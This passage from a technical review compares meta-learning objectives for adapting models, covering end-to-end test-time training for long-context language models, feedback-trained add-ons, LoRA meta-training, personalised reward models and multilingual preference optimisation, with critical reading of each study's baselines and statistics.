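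*RandLoRA* (2025) compares several methods that restrict how a network's weights can change. It tests them on two large image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using 21 datasets, with 1 to 16 examples per class and with larger training sets. Two of the most restrictive methods worked well with few examples but fell behind with more data. The experiments compare ways of adapting the same pretrained network, so they don't test whether MAML would have produced a better one.

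*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) instead uses meta-learning to choose a pretrained network and its fine-tuning settings together. In tests on several image collections, this beat DINOv2 with settings chosen from a grid of 104 combinations. The meta-learning leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, and ordinary fine-tuning then updates them.

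## Language models that are updated at test time

A language model can keep learning for as long as it processes text, whereas an image classifier adapts once to a few labelled pictures. The text supplies the training signal, because the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) and the prediction can be compared with the token that follows. In test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on each document while processing it, then returns to its initial weights before the next one.

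Each document is a task, the updates are the inner loop, and the outer loop learns the initial weights. Ordinary pretraining minimises the loss of weights that stay fixed, which is the average objective. It therefore doesn't match test-time training, where the weights are updated.

### Two ways to train the initial weights

The main reason to update a language model at test time is to handle long documents. Most language models are Transformers, which use attention to draw on every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) limits attention to the most recent tokens and stores the rest of the document in the model's weights.

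Let $\ell_t(W)$ be the loss on token $t$ for weights $W$. In the simplest version, the model updates its weights after every token:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

There are two ways to train the initial weights $W_0$ on a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{naive}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_0)\qquad\qquad\mathcal L_{\text{E2E}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The naive loss is the ordinary pretraining loss, and the model adapts only at test time. The end-to-end loss evaluates each token's prediction using the weights the model will have when it reaches that token. This is a post-adaptation objective, and its gradient passes through every update, so computing it requires second derivatives. Unlike the one-step MAML objective, it also includes predictions made before adaptation is complete. The first token is predicted zero-shot, the second after one update,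 and so on.

Tandon and colleagues compared the naive and end-to-end losses in a toy experiment on texts of 128 tokens. They removed all the attention layers from a two-block Transformer, so it could use information from earlier tokens only through updates to its weights. With the naive loss, test-time updates made the model only slightly better than the same network without updates. With the end-to-end loss, the updated model did almost as well as a Transformer with full attention, and its predictions improved as it processed more of the text.

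Both variants use the same network and update its weights with a gradient step after each token at test time, so this is a matched test of the objectives. Only the end-to-end loss trains the initial weights so that these updates store something useful for later tokens. The hyperparameter search covered each method's training learning rate, but the appendix doesn't mention a separate search over the naive variant's test-time step size $\eta$. Such a search might have narrowed the gap.

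### Making it work on long documents

Updating after every token is slow because the steps must run one after another, and unstable because a single odd token can cause a huge gradient. Tandon and colleagues therefore update once per batch of about 1,000 tokens. The weights do not yet reflect earlier tokens in the same batch, so the larger models also use attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens.

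Three more changes concern which weights the model updates. The inner loop updates only the MLP layers, the simple feed-forward parts of each block, because updating the attention, embedding and normalisation layers made the outer loop unstable. It also updates them only in the last quarter of the blocks. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three was too few to make good use of long texts, six were enough, and 12 did about as well. Finally, each updated block has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

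Fine-tuning on texts longer than 32,000 tokens remained unstable for models with 125 million and 350 million parameters. A model with 760 million parameters needed an outer batch twice the usual size for the longest texts.

The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens. Tandon and colleagues pretrained each model on web text in pieces of 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned separate copies on books at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. The end-to-end model had a lower loss than a Transformer with full attention by the same margin at every length, and both improved as the texts grew longer. The gap between full attention and the other methods that need less computation widened with length. Four of these methods, including the recurrent networks Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, had higher losses at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000.

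The end-to-end model's lead over full attention came mostly from the early part of each text and was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Up to that point the two models do the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that fixed weights have to suit every position in a long text, while the end-to-end model's initial weights only have to suit the first batch. This can only partly explain the lead, because three quarters of the end-to-end model's blocks are never updated and must still suit the whole text.

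Test-time training compresses the text and loses details that seem irrelevant. In one test, models had to retrieve a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. A model with full attention succeeded 99% of the time, the end-to-end model 6%, and a model with attention over only the last 8,000 tokens 7%, so updating the weights did not help with exact recall. This may be a weakness of the particular design, since *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy on a passkey test at eight times the training length, using a different update rule in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

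The main drawback is training speed. The end-to-end model reads 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because its computation per token stays constant. Training it at that length is 1.2 times as fast, but at 8,000 tokens, where most pretraining takes place, it is 3.4 times slower. This is partly because the fast attention code that Transformers normally use can't compute second derivatives. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary pretrained Transformer and using the end-to-end loss only for the last part of training, but they haven't tested this.

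The large experiments compare the end-to-end model with other architectures but do not include a naive variant of the same size. They show that changing the architecture matters little. A 760-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.827 with full attention, 2.825 with the modified architecture but no updates, and 2.805 with end-to-end training and updates. So the gain comes from the updates and the training that prepares the model for them, but only the toy experiment separates the two.

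### Why constant adaptation suits the post-adaptation objective

Updating a language model at test time avoids several of MAML's usual problems. MAML often trains with a short inner loop but adapts for longer at test time, whereas a language model updated on the text it reads can use the same update rule, batch size and number of steps in training and at test time. The model also returns to its initial weights after each document, so long fine-tuning doesn't erase the benefit of a good initialisation.

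The inner loop also needs no extra data, because the model first predicts each token, which counts towards the outer loss, and then learns from the same token. Each text serves as a task, and 164 billion tokens make about 20 million texts of 8,000 tokens, compared with at most 45 training skills in Meta-World. Having more tasks should reduce the larger optimisation error of the post-adaptation objective.

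The remaining issue is the computation. The size of the gain depends on what else the model can use as memory. In the toy experiment, the weights were the only memory, and the choice of objective made a large difference. With full attention over 8,000 tokens, end-to-end training lowered the loss by 0.022, which gives the correct token about 2% more probability on average. Memory also reduced the need for gradient steps in robot policies.

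Several designs reduce the computation needed for the inner loop. Many of them keep the post-adaptation objective in the outer loop but simplify the inner loop by having each layer learn from its own target instead of the next token. In the 760-million-parameter experiments, a method of this kind reached a loss of 2.818, between the losses of full attention and end-to-end training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) goes back to using the next token as the training signal, but states that full gradients through every adapted layer would require a lot of computation and prevent the model from processing pieces of text in parallel.

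Other papers focus on the data the model learns from. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model select relevant passages from a long text to train on, and finds that the choice of passages is important. This improves the data for the inner loop but leaves open how best to train the initial weights. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), the model learns from several of its own attempts to reason through a question, then writes a final solution with the updated weights. The outer loop trains the initial weights for this procedure, while the inner loop changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a large model so that adapting it takes less compute.

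### Learning from feedback with a small add-on

A language model acting as an agent can also learn from the results of its actions, such as an error from a program it ran. Zou and Donz (2026), in *LARC*, trained an add-on to do this under both objectives. The add-on has 12,288 trainable parameters and changes the input to a frozen language model with about one billion parameters.

In each test the model receives four short programs, one of them correct, and gives each a probability. A computer runs all four on four example inputs and returns each program's share of wrong outputs. The add-on takes two gradient steps on this feedback. Zou and Donz then measure the expected error on 20 new inputs, weighting each program's error by its probability.

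One version of the add-on learned to do well on the new inputs before the two steps and the other to do well after them, with a first-order gradient. Both received the same feedback and started from the same three random seeds. Zou and Donz tested them on 16 groups of tasks with parameter values that were not in the training set:

| Expected error on new inputs | Average objective | Post-adaptation objective |
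|---|---|---|
| Before feedback, mean | 53.95% | 61.26% |
| After two updates, mean | 29.30% | 24.61% |
| After two updates, first seed | 21.90% | 20.46% |
| After two updates, second seed | 31.47% | 41.93% |
| After two updates, third seed | 34.53% | 11.44% |

Adapting cut the error by 24.65 points under the average objective and by 36.65 points under the post-adaptation objective. Most of the 12-point difference comes from a worse start, since the post-adaptation version began 7.31 points behind and finished 4.69 points ahead. When Zou and Donz shuffled the errors among the four programs, the updates brought no reliable benefit, so the feedback itself mattered.

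The 4.69-point lead is weak evidence for the post-adaptation objective. That objective led by 1.45 points on the first seed and 23.09 on the third, but trailed by 10.46 on the second. Zou and Donz give a 99% interval of 1.19 to 8.88 points for the lead, but the interval accounts only for variation between tasks, and the standard error across the three seeds is about 10 points. The lead also disappears if the model picks its most probable program, with errors of 15.49% for the average objective and 16.04% for the post-adaptation objective. Zou and Donz selected the average objective by a rule fixed in advance, which favoured the objective with the more reliable benefit from feedback.

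Neither version is a good way to solve this problem, because choosing the program with the fewest errors on the examples gives an error of 0.78% without any learning. The study is useful as a controlled test of adaptation, but it is small, with one model and three seeds per objective.

### When updates accumulate

Zou and Donz also tested an add-on that keeps its updates for a long time. They replayed 3,321 continuous-integration jobs (the automatic builds and tests that run when programmers change code) from the public projects NumPy and pandas. The model predicted whether each job would end in success, failure, cancellation or something else. When a job finished, the add-on took a gradient step on the result and kept the change for later predictions. The loss was a squared error on the predicted probabilities, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst.

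Keeping the updates raised the loss from 0.1274 to 0.1808, and the loss rose for all three seeds. A mixture of four simple predictors, such as the result of the last similar job, had a loss of 0.1024. The increase came mainly from pandas, where the updates improved predictions for jobs that failed or were cancelled but made them much worse for successful jobs, which were far more common.

The step size was part of the problem. The first pandas results came from eight jobs that all ended in the "other" category, and updating on them raised the loss even on those eight jobs, in one case from 0.51 to 3.01. Steps a tenth as large lowered the loss on that batch for two of the three seeds but did not reliably help with later jobs. Over the first 736 predictions, the mean loss was 0.297 with the original steps, 0.320 with the smaller ones and 0.210 with no updates.

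This replay doesn't compare the two objectives, because Zou and Donz used only initial weights trained on the average objective, followed by ordinary training on earlier jobs. That training did not prepare the add-on for long sequences of updates from delayed and uneven feedback. End-to-end training removes this mismatch for text, so the post-adaptation objective might have helped here. It would have needed an inner loop as long as the replay, which two-step training would not provide.

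There is even less evidence on complete agents. The add-on is part of Orbit, a released agent with one billion parameters, but in the published tests its initial weights stayed fixed throughout each task and only its stored records changed. It completed 56 of 134 simulated household tasks and one of 90 simulated science tasks, so these scores don't measure the value of gradient updates.

### Fine-tuning and preference learning

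Researchers have also applied MAML when fine-tuning pretrained language models on particular tasks or on people's preferences. To judge MAML's objective from these experiments, we need to know whether the baseline was a properly tuned multi-task model and whether the MAML-trained model adapted at test time.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *META-LORA*, trained one shared LoRA adapter on several tasks with first-order MAML. In every iteration, copies of the adapter each took three steps on a separate task, and the outer loop then updated the shared adapter. At test time, the model used the shared adapter without further adaptation. The experiment therefore optimised performance after adaptation but measured zero-shot performance, which favours multi-task training on the average loss.

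With 50 examples from each of five tasks, META-LORA averaged 39.00% on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, using a model with 7 billion parameters. An ordinary LoRA adapter averaged 28.70% after training on all 439,950 examples. But ordinary LoRA also did better with less data, reaching 36.75% with the same 50 examples per task. With a 13-billion-parameter model and 50 examples per task, the two methods were nearly equal, at 43.76% and 43.51%.

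The cleanest test removes the inner loop from META-LORA, which leaves multi-task training. The largest resulting drop in average score was 1.07 points, with the smaller model and 50 examples per task. Cheng and colleagues don't describe separate tuning for this version or report how much scores vary between runs. This version also learned from half as many examples in each iteration, because it dropped those that META-LORA uses to adapt. A one-point advantage could therefore easily come from something other than the objective. If the effect is real, it may arise because first-order MAML tends to favour weights for which a step on one batch also helps on another.

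Adaptation is a more natural fit for personalised reward models, which score a language model's answers according to each user's preferences. The tasks are ambiguous, because two users may disagree about the same pair of answers and the text doesn't show which user is asking. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of two shared scoring functions. MAML learns the starting weights, and adapting to a new user takes one gradient step on their few recorded choices. The outer loop also gives more weight to users whose preferences are hard to predict.

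On conversations from 1,287 users, the method correctly predicted new users' choices 65.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a single model trained on everyone and never adapted. Across all the data sets, it beat the best competitor by around one percentage point. This overstates the method's effect, because its best version uses features from a newer pretrained reward model than most competitors do. With the older features, its lead over the best competitor, averaged over all users, falls to between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

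These experiments adapt models at test time, but they don't compare meta-learning with adaptation from a tuned multi-task starting point. When Cai and colleagues removed meta-learning, accuracy on new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, but that version trained each user's weights separately. A multi-task baseline would train one shared set of weights on the average objective, then apply the same gradient step. Without that baseline, the gain could come from sharing information between users, which multi-task training also does.

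Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, come closest to a full comparison. They treat each language as a task and aim to learn from people's preferences in a new one with as few as 100 examples. They mainly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. After first-order MAML on four languages, they adapt the model to a fifth. The multi-task baseline uses the same code with the inner step size set to zero, and is then adapted to the new language in the same way.

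A separate reward model compared each model's answers with those of the original, untrained model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it preferred the trained model. Gemma is a language model with 270 million parameters, and BLOOM has 7.1 billion:

| Model and new language | Examples | MAML, then DPO | Multi-task, then DPO | DPO on the new language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Arabic | 100 | 75.4 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
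| Gemma, Kannada | 100 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemma, French | 100 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 53.8 |
| BLOOM, French | 100 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| BLOOM, French | 8,000 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| BLOOM, French | 40,000 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 67.4 |

With 100 examples, MAML had a large lead when Gemma learned a language unrelated to the four Romance languages used in training. For French and Catalan, the two methods scored within a point of each other. With 40,000 examples, multi-task training led by two to three points in all three languages for BLOOM, but MAML led by four to ten points for Gemma. Lin and colleagues expect the benefit of meta-training to fade when the new language has more examples than meta-training used, which fits the BLOOM results but not the Gemma results.

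The gaps of 14 and 21 points on Arabic and Kannada are surprisingly large. A model can tell which language it is reading, so the tasks don't obviously force a compromise. The inner steps are tiny, with step sizes between 0.00003 and 0.00025, so the two objectives are probably almost the same, as in the robot experiment with DP3. Part of the gap may therefore come from a weak baseline. The paper describes how learning rates were chosen for MAML but mentions no separate search for multi-task training. The baseline also sets the inner step to zero, so it doesn't use the examples that MAML uses for that step.

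The results are also limited because the comparison is with an untrained model, and Gemma's sample answers in Romanian contain malformed sentences even after MAML. On the much larger BLOOM, MAML led by 1 to 5 points in the three Romance languages with 100 examples, but the order reversed at 40,000 examples. This suggests that multi-task training is the better start when data in the new language are plentiful.
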